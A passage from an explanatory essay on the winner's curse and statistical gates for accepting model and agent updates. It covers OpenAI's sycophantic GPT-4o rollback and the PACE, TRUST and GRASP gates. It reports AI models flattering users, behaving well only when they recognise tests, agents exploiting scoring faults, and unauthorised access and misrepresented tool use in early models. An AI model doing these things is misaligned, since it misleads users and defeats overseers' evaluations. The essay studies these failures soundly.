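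As in the Gaussian model of a single round, the calculation keeps only the fraction h² of a measurement's distance from the average. Experiments with larger standard errors have a smaller h², so their estimates shrink more.

If the assumed distribution is right, the estimate needs no further correction for selection. It already gives the average true effect of all features with the same measured effect, and the decision to launch depends only on that measurement. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reasoning fails if a company tests the same change repeatedly and estimates its effect from only the successful tests.

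Kessler applied shrinkage to the features that met Amazon's launch criteria in 2023. The corrected total was 41% of the sum of the measured gains, with a 95% interval from 39% to 43%. The correction also raised one product group's share of the total from 7.3% to about 10% and lowered another's from 3.0% to 1.5%. A company that set budgets by the uncorrected gains would have favoured groups whose measured gains came more from noise.

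The narrow interval does not account for errors in the model. Kessler assumed that true effects are normally distributed and that features do not interact, and had no repeated tests to check the 41% figure. In simulations, shrinkage reduced the bias unless true effects were more than twice as spread out as the company assumed.

Mudd and colleagues used 167 experiments that Meta ran twice, the second time on a new sample, and measured how well each estimate from the first test predicted the result of the second.

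| Estimate from the first test | Average error × 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1.280 |
| Ordinary shrinkage | 1.121 |
| Hybrid shrinkage | 1.012 |

Ordinary shrinkage reduced the error by 12%, and the hybrid method reduced it by 21%. The second test is noisy too, so even a perfect estimate would have had some error, and the true improvement was probably larger.

Ordinary shrinkage can shrink rare big successes too much. The hybrid method addresses this by widening the assumed spread of true effects when a measurement is large. Suppose the prior has a mean of zero and both the standard error and the spread of true effects equal 1. Ordinary shrinkage halves every measurement, so a result of 2 becomes 1 and a result of 10 becomes 5. The hybrid method turns 2 into about 1.1 and 10 into about 9.6.

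Shrinkage also reduces random error in experiments that nobody selected, so not all of the improvement came from removing the winner's curse. In an earlier version of the paper, by Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), the 90% intervals contained the value they should 92% of the time without correction and 91% of the time with either form of shrinkage, so selection doesn't seem to have badly distorted the uncorrected intervals in this collection.

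Shrinkage that assumes an average effect of zero, as Meta's method does, changes little about what a company ships. Positive estimates get smaller but stay positive, so a company that launches anything with a positive estimate makes the same choices. The correction changes a decision only if the company requires gains to cover a switching cost, or if its past experiments show that the average proposal does harm.

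## The April 2025 GPT-4o update, where the measures missed the harm

In April 2025, OpenAI tested several new versions of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and shipped the one that users liked best. That version flattered people and agreed with them so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its good test results were probably not a fluke, because users did prefer its answers. But none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and a larger test of the same kind would not have measured it either.

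### How the update passed review

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each update combines many small training changes that teams first test separately. One of the April changes rewarded the kinds of answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

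*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose among the candidates. Engineers made many versions, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations, then A/B tested these on a small share of users. Users preferred the answers from a version employees called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

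The offline evaluations, which cover skills such as maths and coding as well as personality, also looked good. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI's written principles for its models discouraged sycophancy, and employees had discussed the risk, but no launch test measured it.

The only warning came from people who had spent time talking to the model. OpenAI says some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off" but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users, and employees set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because a team that could name the problem could also have written a quick test for it.

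OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions justified withholding an update that had scored well. It chose to launch, and completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once. When one asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. It later said that launching had been "the wrong call".

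### Who had to prove what

OpenAI could have kept the incumbent, and considered doing so, which made the process closer to keep-if-better than to forced promotion in the strict sense. Good scores were enough to justify a launch, and anyone who wanted to keep the old version needed evidence strong enough to outweigh them. Nobody could produce a score for a harm that no test measured, so the process protected against such harms little better than forced promotion would have.

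OpenAI has not said how often its testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well, so even in hindsight it is hard to judge whether their objections should have stopped this one. If testers object to most updates, an objection is weak evidence, and giving them a veto would block many improvements.

But OpenAI could have put off choosing between launching the update and abandoning it while it checked a sample of the update's answers for flattery. The gates in Ma and Wu's robot experiment similarly deferred decisions when the evidence was unclear. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. A short delay would have been a small drawback compared with the risk of a bad update to a product that, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people used each week.

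Keeping the incumbent would not have solved the whole problem either. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept GG to avoid losing its gains in maths, science and coding. As in self-play, comparing each version only with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline. Comparing HH with a much older version would have given OpenAI a better chance of noticing the problem, provided that someone measured sycophancy.

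### Noise and systematic error

A candidate's score can differ from its true value for two reasons:

measured effect = true effect + bias + noise.

Unlike noise, bias would remain even in an unlimited test, because the measure rewards something other than what the team wants.

The Gaussian model of a single round can include both. Suppose the candidates' biases average zero, vary independently of their true effects, and have a standard deviation of b. With an unlimited test, the noise vanishes but the winner's score is still too high by an average of

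b²κ_K / √(s² + b²).

With four candidates and s = b = 2 percentage points, that is about 1.5 points, or half the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate. A held-out set scored with the same measure would not reveal the bias, because it is the same on new items.

The independence assumption probably doesn't hold for GPT-4o. The new training signal rewarded answers that users would give a thumbs-up, and OpenAI's A/B tests also count thumbs-up ratings. A version that had learned to flatter therefore had an advantage in the test meant to check it. Adding more users to the A/B test would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of their approval and probably made the case for launching look stronger.

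A different test might have helped. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The full launch exposed the problem quickly, partly because many more people used the model and partly because they described what was wrong with it, which can't be learned from a count of ratings.

Ma and Wu measured the two kinds of error separately in a second, even simpler simulation, where a push of strength a moves an object by a − ca². They fitted a straight line to 32 gentle pushes, for which the curve is almost straight, then used that line as a simulator to choose stronger pushes. With c = 0.35, a push that should move the object 0.65 units according to the line moves it only about 0.53. That error is about twice the tolerance of 0.06.

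Each search started with a random push and kept modifying the best one so far. It scored each push by how many of 16 targets it hit in the simulator. Some searches reused the same 16 targets throughout, while others drew new ones for every push. After 256 pushes, Ma and Wu scored the winner on 128 separate targets, both in the simulator and under the true physics. The table shows the average gaps in percentage points over 32 runs.

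| Gap, with c = 0.35 | Same targets reused | New targets for each push |
|---|---|---|
| Winning score minus simulator score on separate targets | 11.5 | 19.3 |
| Simulator score minus true score on separate targets | 40.8 | 41.9 |

The first gap is the winner's curse. The second comes from the simulator's bias, and drawing new targets did not reduce it. When the true relationship was a straight line (c = 0), the simulator had the right form, and the second gap was only 0.15 points with reused targets and 0.32 with new ones.

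New targets made the winner's curse larger, as new data splits did in some hyperparameter searches. The 95% intervals for the second gap are wide, from about 26 to 55 points, and a one-push simulation can't establish how large the bias is in tests of language models. It does show that fresh test data isn't the same as independent evidence, since only real pushes could have exposed the error here.

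### What OpenAI changed afterwards

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch. It said it would do this based on qualitative signals or imperfect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. This would shift some of the burden of proof to those who want to launch. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases run an early trial with volunteers.

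OpenAI later added tests for sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main non-reasoning GPT-5 model a sycophancy score of 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This is a sensible way to reduce a known fault, but it makes a later test less independent if the test uses the same grader, or one that fails to detect the same kinds of sycophancy. The measurements on real traffic show that the improvement extended beyond a fixed set of test prompts, but they would not reveal a form of flattery that the grader can't detect.

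A newer method looks for problems that nobody has written a test for. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations with an older model, removing that model's last answer and having the candidate write a new one. OpenAI then searches the new answers for unwanted behaviour. It used about 1.3 million conversations to study a series of releases. Its estimates of how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were closer to a factor of ten.

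The search would also have uncovered a new fault before release, in which one model used its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. But OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and past conversations may differ from those people have with a new model.

The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), divides the task of finding bad behaviour into a sample-size problem and an auditing problem. In April 2025 the obstacle was auditing. HH's flattery was common enough to show up in a modest sample, but OpenAI had no systematic check that would have flagged it as a fault.

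At least one kind of behaviour test can now block the use of a model at OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that the model had to pass before employees could use it widely as a coding agent. That evaluation covers more dangerous conduct than flattery. The promise was about letting testers' doubts alone hold back a launch, and it is unclear whether that has happened since 2025. The commercial pressure also remained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an October 2025 memo set a goal of raising ChatGPT's daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

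### When a model recognises the test

Alignment evaluations check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example whether it lies or works around restrictions. They are open to another systematic error, because a model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) that test results could therefore fail to predict how a model behaves after release.

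The model does not have to be trying to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a model that has overfitted to features of the tests from one that uses those features to pursue different goals in different settings. The two can behave identically throughout an evaluation.

Suppose a team makes ten repaired versions of a model that failed an alignment test. Six still misbehave in the test, three behave well everywhere, and one behaves well only when it recognises a test. A perfectly precise test rejects the six and passes the other four. This usefully raises the share of sound models from 30% to 75%, but it also raises the share that behaves well only under test from 10% to 25%. Running the same test on more items can't separate that version from the sound ones. If recognising the test also earned it a slightly higher score, a rule that promotes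 the top scorer would pick it every time.

No developer appears to have reported making several candidate models and releasing the one with the best alignment score. The closest case is the GPT-4o update. OpenAI chose its shortlist of candidates partly by safety scores, but its safety tests at the time dealt mostly with misuse. An evaluation that can block a release can also have a similar effect if a team keeps repairing and retesting a model until it passes.

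Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, acknowledges this risk. Anthropic doesn't train directly on its alignment audits, but it does act on their findings, and it warns that frequent rounds of changes and retesting can overfit a model to the tests. As a safeguard, it keeps three sets of data apart. When an audit finds a fault, staff build a small test that reproduces it, try repairs against that test, and train on a third set of data. They hold back the audit itself as a final check. This limits overfitting, but a model that recognises audits in general could still pass a new one.

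Such recognition already makes some results hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model because the model so often said it was being tested. The news site Transformer reports that Apollo, which tested GPT-6 Astra, considered the model's low rate of misbehaviour weak evidence either way for the same reason. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures but also mentioned being in a test significantly more often. The scores alone therefore can't establish that the improvement is real, though it may well be.

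Developers can try to make tests harder to recognise. In a 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called test recognition the biggest challenge in its alignment assessments. It ran most of its important tests both normally and while suppressing internal activity that could lead the model to believe it was being tested. OpenAI's replayed conversations are another approach. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost all items from traditional evaluations.

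But ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to do something catastrophic. The UK AI Security Institute notes that it may be impossible to fully prevent models from recognizing tests of high-stakes tasks, because developers probably don't yet use models for such tasks and a model given one could reasonably suspect a test. The most serious failures are therefore among the hardest to test for realistically.

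Limited real-world use can reveal some of the problems that evaluations miss. The most worrying behaviour Anthropic saw in early versions of Mythos Preview came from its own employees' use of the model rather than its evaluations. Anthropic added training against behaviour such as gaining unauthorised access and destructive workarounds. It developed this training without repeatedly checking it against any evaluation, and avoided copying the settings in which the problems had appeared, so that better behaviour in those settings would be evidence of general improvement.

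## Statistical tests before an agent may change itself

A statistical test can limit how often a candidate is promoted by luck alone, but it can't reveal that a score measures the wrong thing. In 2026, several researchers built such tests into agents that edit themselves, and the agents accepted far fewer worthless edits. Whether the agents ended up better is less clear. In some experiments, agents with stricter tests finished slightly ahead of agents that kept any edit with a better score. In others they finished slightly behind, and most of the differences were within the noise.

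### PACE, a test that works by betting

ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a gate that treats each comparison between the candidate and the incumbent as a bet:

1. The candidate and the incumbent answer the same item.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, the item doesn't count.
3. If only one is right, an imaginary gambler, who starts with a wealth of 1, bets half of it on the candidate. The wealth grows by half if the candidate was right and shrinks by half if the incumbent was.
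4. If the wealth reaches 20, the loop stops testing and promotes the candidate.
5. If the items run out first, the incumbent stays.

Eight straight wins are enough, because 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6, while seven give only 1.5⁷ ≈ 17.1. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins, and a candidate with two losses needs eleven.

With a limit of 20, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of being promoted. If the two versions are equally good, each disagreement is a fair bet, so the gambler's average wealth stays at 1 whatever rule the gambler uses for stopping. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20. If wealth reached 20 more than 5% of the time, the average would be above 20 × 0.05 = 1, which is impossible in a fair game. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the bets are unfavourable and the chance is lower still.

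This is why the team can check the result after every item. An ordinary 5% test needs only five straight wins, but its error rate holds only if the team fixes the number of items in advance and checks the result once. If the team checks after every item and stops at the first good result, it has many more chances to get one by luck.

However, PACE misses small improvements. With ZayxShawn's usual 40 items, a candidate needs a measured lead of at least 20 percentage points. Adding items doesn't fully solve this, because the gambler always bets half its wealth, which then tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that differs from the incumbent on 20% of items and wins 60% of those is 4 points better, but PACE would reject it more than half the time even with unlimited items. Smaller bets would help such candidates but would take longer to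 confirm large gains.

### What the 5% limit covers

The limit applies only to a single candidate, chosen before the test and tested on items that played no part in choosing it. If an agent proposes 30 worthless edits over a run and each has a 5% chance of passing, it will falsely promote 1.5 of them on average. ZayxShawn states that the guarantee is per decision, and rejected a correction for the whole run because it sometimes missed the only real improvement.

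The limit also fails if the loop picks the best of several candidates and then tests it on the same items. With four candidates, the chance that a worthless one passes can reach 20%. The team can avoid this by choosing the candidate on some items and testing it on others.

Reusing items between rounds is harder to deal with, and Hu and Tang point out that it also voids the guarantee. If the proposer has seen the agent's mistakes on those items, its next edit may work better on them than on new ones. The incumbent's earlier luck on the same items has the opposite effect, making the next candidate's bets harder to win. The net effect could go either way. PACE's experiments reuse the same 40 items every round, so their low error rates are an empirical finding that the theorem doesn't guarantee.

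### One real improvement, or none

ZayxShawn tested the gate on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Another language model suggested one change to the system prompt each round. A promotion counted as false if accuracy did not rise in a separate audit on 120 problems.

In one experiment, the prompt started with a harmful instruction. Removing it was a large, real improvement, and most other edits did little. In another, no large improvement was available, and the models' answers varied randomly between attempts, as they usually do in deployed products. The table shows averages per run on grade-school maths, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

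| Experiment and model | Promotions, keep-if-better | False, keep-if-better | Change, keep-if-better | Promotions, PACE | Change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real gain, 1.5B | 3.4 | 42% | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| One real gain, 3B | 3.0 | 30% | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No real gain, 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No real gain, 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No real gain, 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

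PACE found the real improvement every time and promoted nothing else. It also used about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better, because a large improvement soon reaches the limit.

The effect on final accuracy is less certain. The 1.5B model gained the same amount under both rules. The 3B model gained 20 points more under PACE, but the five keep-if-better runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance. When ZayxShawn planted a milder fault, worth about 18 points, keep-if-better recovered all 18 and PACE recovered 14.

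The experiment without a real gain tests only whether a gate can reject changes. A rule that rejected everything would have done just as well. The Hoeffding gate in Ma and Wu's robot simulation behaved this way, admitting neither harmful updates nor good ones. A simpler test with a fixed number of items also made less than one promotion per run.

Many of the false promotions were harmless. The 3B model had 13 per run and lost no accuracy. But each one changes the agent's behaviour for no reason, and the smallest model got worse.

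### Limiting errors over a whole run

A team can instead limit the chance of making even one false promotion in the whole run. The Statistical Gödel Machine, a method from 2025, does this because it treats every accepted edit as irreversible. It has a fixed error budget and gives each round a smaller share than the last. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds on it with a gate for an agent that can edit its own harness. But Sengupta left the gate out of the live coding experiments because it took too long to run, so their results don't show how well it works.

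A limit on the chance of any false promotion during a whole run can be so strict that the agent stops improving. Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, compared several gates over 30 rounds with 40 test items in each. They allowed two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine up to a 50% chance of at least one false promotion per run. Even with this loose limit, one version never accepted an update, and the other accepted three updates across 30 runs.

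The second version uses a Hoeffding bound. With 40 items, the standard formula requires a measured lead of about 32 points in the first round and 52 points in the last, which few edits achieve.

If a team can undo a bad edit, it makes more sense to limit the share of accepted updates that are bad than to limit the chance of accepting any bad update at all. One mistake among ten good updates may be acceptable. TRUST, the gate that Gao and colleagues propose, controls this share.

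### How TRUST works

The team first sets a tolerated loss, which was 10 percentage points in the main experiments. An accepted update counts as an error only if it makes the agent worse by at least that much. The error budget was 30%, which guarantees that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted updates lose 10 points or more. This guarantee is loose, because an agent could accept several updates that each make it 9 points worse without violating it.

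The tolerated loss makes good updates easier to accept, because the test only has to rule out a large loss. A tie then counts as weak evidence in the candidate's favour, since a version 10 points worse would tie less often and lose more often. For a gambler who bets half, a win multiplies wealth by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a loss by 0.5. TRUST averages the wealth of four gamblers, who bet 10%, 25%, 50% and 75%, so it depends less than PACE on choosing the right bet size.

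TRUST spreads the error budget over the rounds. With 30 rounds, the first round gets an error level of 30%/30 = 1%, so the average wealth must reach 100. The required wealth falls as the agent accepts more updates, because one error then makes up a smaller share of the accepted updates. After four acceptances, the default error level is 5% and the wealth must reach 20. By these formulas, a candidate with five wins and 35 ties would pass in the first round, while PACE requires eight wins.

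A language model also reads the proposed edit and the results of earlier rounds, then gives promising candidates a larger share of the budget. The guarantee holds even if the model judges badly, because it can't allocate more than the total budget. The model may not add much, since in the one setting where Gao and colleagues removed it, the agent's final score fell from 44.9% to 43.8%, a difference within the noise.

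The last part corrects for reused items. Each round draws 40 items from the same pool of 200, and TRUST raises the threshold for promotion in proportion to the chance that an item has appeared before. At the chosen strength, this correction allows for 2 points of false advantage. The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that a candidate that is truly at least 10 points worse still scores at least 8 points worse, on average, on the reused items.

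The paper gives no way to check this from data, and it could fail early in a run. Each round, the agent's proposer writes three edits and the loop picks the one that scores best on 20 items from the previous round. In the second round, those 20 are half of all the reused items. If luck raised the winner's score on them by 10 points, its average on all the reused items would be 5 points too high, which is more than the correction allows. Once the loop has used the whole pool, the same luck would raise that average by only 1 point.

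### What TRUST achieved

Gao and colleagues tested the gates on questions that require combining facts (HotpotQA), reading comprehension (DROP) and programming problems (APPS). Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, each worked on all three. The agent could edit its reasoning rules, memory, workflow and choice of context. The researchers built weaknesses into the starting harness so that the proposer would have something large to fix.

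They ran each gate five times in each of the six settings and scored every incumbent and tested candidate on 300 held-out items. The table shows averages over the six settings. The last column gives the largest drop in held-out score from an earlier peak during a run.

| Gate | Final gain, points | Accepted updates that were no improvement | Improving candidates accepted | Largest drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
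| TRUST | 24.84 | 2.78% | 14% | 0.05 |
| Keep-if-better | 23.64 | 45.59% | 51% | 4.96 |
| PACE | 22.40 | 1.11% | 8% | 0.01 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding | 2.77 | 0% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Bernstein | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The error figures count every accepted update that failed to raise the held-out score, which is a stricter standard than the guarantee uses. Even by this standard, TRUST's figures were far below its 30% error budget.

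Keep-if-better made one of these errors in round 17 of a programming run, when the proposer added an instruction for the solver to check its program against the first example before finishing. The new version did better than the incumbent on four of the 40 validation problems, worse on two and equally well on 34. Keep-if-better accepted it for a measured gain of 4 points, but it scored lower than the incumbent on the held-out problems. Under PACE, four wins and two losses give a wealth of 1.27, far below the threshold of 20.

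TRUST rejected six out of seven improving candidates and still finished with the highest average gain. The planted weaknesses help explain this, because a few large fixes provided most of the available improvement, and if the gate rejected one, the proposer could suggest something similar later. An agent that improves through many small steps would lose more from rejecting improving candidates.

TRUST finished higher than PACE in all six settings. Against keep-if-better, it won four settings and lost two, with differences ranging from +7.1 to −4.8 points. Its average lead over keep-if-better was 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.7, so the experiment does not show that TRUST produces a better final agent. In one of the six settings, TRUST's correction strength of 0.01 had the highest reported gain of those tried. If Gao and colleagues chose it for that reason, the winner's curse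 slightly inflates TRUST's figure.

The clearer benefit is stability, which matters a lot if every new incumbent goes straight to users. A 5-point drop along the way matters little if the team uses only the last version.

### Do stricter gates produce better agents?

These results seem to conflict with Hu and Tang's pre-registered study, in which none of the stricter rules beat keep-if-better over whole runs. The table compares the three studies. For Hu and Tang's study, it uses the runs with 16 selection items.

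| | Hu and Tang | ZayxShawn | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Sorting questions and bank messages, maths | Maths, science questions | Fact-finding, reading, programming |
| Starting point | One-sentence instruction | Planted fault, or an ordinary prompt | Harness with planted weaknesses |
| Candidates per round | Four | One | Three, screened down to one |
| Selection items | Same 16 every round | Same 40 every round | 40 drawn from 200 each round |
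| Main outcome | Final held-out gain | False promotions | False promotions and final gain |
| Final gain of stricter rules minus keep-if-better, points | −1.6 to about −5 | −4 to +20 | TRUST +1.2, PACE −1.2 |

Much of the conflict between the studies disappears when each outcome is considered separately. ZayxShawn and Gao and colleagues both found that a strict test prevents most false promotions. Hu and Tang found that a stricter gate improved isolated decisions, mainly by promoting less often. The studies disagree much less about final gains than their headline results suggest, because a false promotion often does little harm and rejecting an improvement can do a lot of harm.

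The size of the available improvements probably explains most of what remains. Removing a planted fault can raise accuracy by 50 points or more, which any reasonable test will detect. In Hu and Tang's question-sorting task, the first rewrites typically gained far less than the lead that the McNemar test required with 16 items, and PACE would have required a lead of 50 points. A strict gate on a tiny selection set therefore rejects nearly every candidate, including good ones.

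Lock-in may also have made keep-if-better look more effective in the pre-registered study by making the rule more cautious. Gao and colleagues drew a new sample each round, which removed this accidental protection and created a new chance of a lucky promotion every time. ZayxShawn's experiment had many promotions without a real gain, which suggests that the incumbent's score varied from round to round there too, because with a stored score, luck alone would set only a handful of new records in a run.

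The number of candidates matters as well. Hu and Tang applied McNemar's test to the best of four candidates on the same items used to select it, so its score was already inflated. TRUST's screening used a separate draw of items, although the two draws could overlap. The models also differed, and larger ones may write better edits. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

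The evidence that a gate is better than no gate is much stronger. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that works with simulated patient records and keeps a small library of written instructions. After each batch of 48 tasks, a language model proposes edits to the library. The gate then tries each edit on 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed, and compares the results with a fresh run of the current library. It accepts an edit only if the edit fixes more tasks than it breaks relative to that run, and fails no more of the previously solved tasks than that run does.

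| Rule | Edits proposed per batch | Success on test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No written instructions | – | 40.6% |
| Apply every edit | 1 | 40.1% |
| Gate | 1 | 73.4% |
| Apply every edit | 4 | 63.5% |
| Apply one edit at random | 4 | 67.2% |
| Gate without the limit on broken tasks | 4 | 81.8% |
| Full gate | 4 | 88.8% |

With one edit per batch, the gate only decides whether to accept or reject it, and this raised success by 33 points. That figure is imprecise because the gated runs had a standard deviation of 23 points. With four edits per batch, the gate also chooses the best one, so some of its advantage comes from that choice. The rule without the limit on broken tasks, which is close to keep-if-better, accounts for most of the improvement over having no gate. The stricter rule adds another 7 points.

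Moll and colleagues also added the gate to five other methods of self-improvement. With one proposal at a time, it improved all five on familiar kinds of task, by 1.6 to 15 points, but none on new kinds. Their own method improved on both kinds, which they attribute to a small library whose entries the agent can change or delete; a gate can only block bad additions, not repair existing entries.

A threshold of zero can still be too lenient. *Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about long chat histories and revises its own prompts. Its gate accepted any revision that did not lower the score on held-out questions. In four of five data splits, held-out accuracy rose by 5 to 10 points. In the fifth, the gate accepted revisions whose gains were within the noise, and the final improvement was 1 point. Nakajima recommends a higher threshold when the agent is already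 doing well. This fits the Bayes threshold, since improvements get rarer as the incumbent gets better.

### When a better version costs too much

An update can also be a bad trade because it makes the agent more expensive to run. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent that can propose changes to its own prompts, tools and notes. A program that the agent can't edit accepts a change if scores on two sets of tasks, one of them held out, fall by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the new version costs no more than 1.5 times as much as the incumbent. A person reviews any gain above 0.3, which is sensible because the agent's proposals had exploited faults in the scoring several times.

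The only update that reached this gate was four pieces of advice drawn from the agent's earlier runs, such as not repeating searches that had already failed. It raised the score on the first set from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at a perfect 1.000. But the agent now ran more experiments, its cost rose to 2.02 times the incumbent's, and the gate rejected the update.

Without the cost limit, this gate would have accepted the new version, since the gate doesn't require any improvement. Ganesan notes that the gain came from a single run and was within the noise, and that a person should decide whether it was worth twice the cost. Two attempts by the old version might have done as well for the same money, but the experiment didn't test this.

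Testing also takes time and money. Checking this one update took 57 minutes and cost $8.22, about as much as the agent spent on some of its research problems. In Moll and colleagues' experiment, the gate added about 411 calls to the agent for every batch of 48 tasks. That may be acceptable in a simulation but impractical where running the agent is slow or affects real people.

Cost limits have the same weakness as PACE's error limit, because they apply to one decision at a time. Five updates that each raise the cost by half would all pass Ganesan's limit, but together they would make the agent more than seven times as expensive. Its score could also fall by up to 0.03 per update, or 0.15 in total. Comparing each candidate with the original version as well as the incumbent would catch both kinds of drift.

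## Selection procedures that can return no winner

When a proposed edit fails its test, PACE and TRUST keep the incumbent. Statisticians have studied such choices since the 1950s, and some of their procedures include "none of these" as a formal answer with its own error rate. Newer methods can also defer on some cases and decide the rest. Allowing no winner usually requires extra testing, and it protects a team only if the evaluation doesn't show gains for candidates with no real benefit. Many published evaluations of data-driven decisions do show such gains.

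### Beating a fixed standard

Paulson (1952), in *On the Comparison of Several Experimental Categories with a Control*, studied how to find the best of several options when one of them is a standard or control. Bechhofer and Turnbull, in *A (k+1)-Decision Two-Stage Selection Procedure for Comparing k Normal Means*, later described a procedure for k options and a fixed standard. It has k + 1 possible answers, one for each option and one for "none", and it comes with two guarantees:

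- If no option beats the standard, the answer is "none" with at least a chosen probability.
- If the best option beats both the standard and the runner-up by a chosen margin, the procedure picks it with at least a chosen probability.

In their example, a buyer can buy one of three lots of bolts but only wants one with an average strength of at least 60,000 pounds per square inch (psi). The buyer wants a 95% chance of buying nothing if every lot is too weak, and a 90% chance of buying the best lot if it is at least 250 psi above both the standard and the next-best lot. Testing 16 bolts from each lot gives a standard deviation of about 753 psi, and the formula then gives a sample size of 112 bolts per lot. The buyer takes the strongest lot if its average is above 60,156 psi and otherwise buys nothing.

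The extra 156 psi is about 2.2 standard errors. With only one lot, about 1.7 would be enough for the same 95% guarantee, but with three lots there are three chances for one to exceed the threshold by luck.

Allowing the procedure to select none of the lots more than doubles the number of bolts that must be tested here. If the buyer had to take one of the lots and only wanted a 90% chance of picking the best when it led by 250 psi, about 46 bolts per lot would be enough. Even with 112 bolts per lot, the procedure often rejects a lot that is only slightly better than the standard. A lot with a true average of 60,100 psi would pass about one time in five.

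The standard for the bolts is a known number, but a team usually has to measure its incumbent too. *Comparison with a Standard via Fully Sequential Procedures* (Kim, 2003) covers both situations. The procedure takes one observation at a time from each remaining option and drops an option once it is clearly behind. The standard gets a head start of half the chosen margin. In one set of simulations, where five alternatives were exactly as good as the standard, the procedure took an average of 1,283 observations to reach an answer when the standard's performance was known and 2,239 when it wasn't.

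Testing the options under the same conditions can reduce the number of observations needed. When their results had a correlation of 0.75, the number fell from 2,239 to 633, because shared luck cancels out when the options are compared with each other. It doesn't cancel out when they are compared with a fixed number, such as a target of 90% accuracy. Nelson and Goldsman (2001), in *Comparisons with a Standard in Simulation Experiments*, warn that sharing conditions can then be counterproductive.

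A selection procedure needs the most observations to return no winner when the alternatives are close to the standard. With 100 alternatives and a known standard, Kim's procedure needed about 5,700 observations when most alternatives were far worse than the standard, and about 319,000 when all of them were equal to it.

### Falling back on a baseline policy

The same idea applies to policies, which are rules that choose an action for each case, such as a treatment for each patient. In 2015, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence policy improvement, which uses part of the data to find a promising policy and the rest to test it. The new policy replaces the baseline only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero.

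Seldonian algorithms, which grew out of this work, let the user specify other requirements, such as a limit on how differently a policy treats two groups. If no candidate passes at the chosen confidence level, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

Both approaches accept or reject a whole policy, but SPIBB (safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping), which Laroche and colleagues published in 2019, can accept part of one. It counts how often each action appears in the data for each situation. Where the count is too low, the new policy copies the baseline, and elsewhere it can differ. But the count doesn't measure how close the actions are in value. SPIBB will choose between two nearly tied actions if the data are plentiful, and it will keep the baseline in a rare situation even if the few available results strongly favor another action.

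### Deferring where good policies disagree

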